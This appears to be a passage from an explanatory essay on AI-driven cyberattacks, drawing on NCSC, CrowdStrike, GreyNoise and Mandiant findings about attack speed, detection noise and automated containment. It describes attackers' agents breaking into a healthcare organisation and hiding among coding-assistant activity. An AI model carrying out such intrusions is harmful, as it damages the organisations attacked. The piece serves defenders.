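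*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC officials found that AI tools work faster than human attackers without them, search more exhaustively and learn immediately from failure. Attackers can now find a forgotten key within minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. But none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the officials' conclusion that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice.

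This agrees with the timelines of real intrusions, in which attackers relied heavily on old flaws and excessive access rights. However, it is an expert judgement, and the officials did not test what would have happened if the victims had been better prepared. They also know only about attacks that somebody noticed, so any quieter agents that use new flaws are less likely to appear in the NCSC's sample.

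The NCSC's advice on "good practice" is sound, but organisations now have to apply it with far fewer exceptions. A company that properly protects 99.9% of its 10,000 accounts still has ten weak ones. A human attacker who gives up after a few hundred accounts has a good chance of missing all ten, but an agent that tries every account will find them.

### Speed against noise

CrowdStrike and Microsoft both conclude that defenders have to match the attackers' pace. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, says that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win", as quoted in coverage of CrowdStrike's report. Keeping pace with hand-offs that take 22 seconds leaves no time for a person to read an alert.

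The NCSC officials say the attacks they saw were noisy and easy to detect, which helps defenders. An agent that tries everything in quick succession leaves many traces. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker only named the target and told an agent to find a way in. The agent succeeded after 90 minutes, during which the defenders could have noticed the probing and blocked it.

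In practice, they would have had to distinguish it from all the other probing. GreyNoise alone counted more than 200,000 PHP2Shell attempts, so few companies could investigate every one. Suspicious activity inside the network is more informative, but it is also getting harder to interpret. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as people do. If many of these leads come from employees' coding assistants, an attacker's agent could go unnoticed among them.

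Detecting an attack also doesn't help much if nobody acts on it in time. In one campaign that CrowdStrike describes, attackers misused a victim's access to AI models to send almost 200,000 requests in two minutes, causing large financial losses. A burst that large is easy to notice, but two minutes is too short for most people to respond. An automatic limit on requests would have contained the damage without anyone having to judge who was sending them.

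Martin reports the NCSC's warning that future tools may put more emphasis on stealth. Stealth usually slows an intruder down. A company that detects intruders after 10 minutes and reacts in 15 would stop the 30-minute intruder in the worked example. An intruder who spreads the same work over eight hours succeeds only if nobody notices for the first 7 hours and 45 minutes. Mandiant's median of 14 days shows that patient intruders often manage this, so defenders may not be able to rely on intruders being noisy for long.

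Some responses should therefore happen without human approval, but not all of them. The case for acting automatically is already strong for imposing limits and isolating single machines, because both are easy to reverse. For central servers, the case depends on error rates under real conditions. Companies that sell automatic isolation could settle much of the argument by publishing their error rates.
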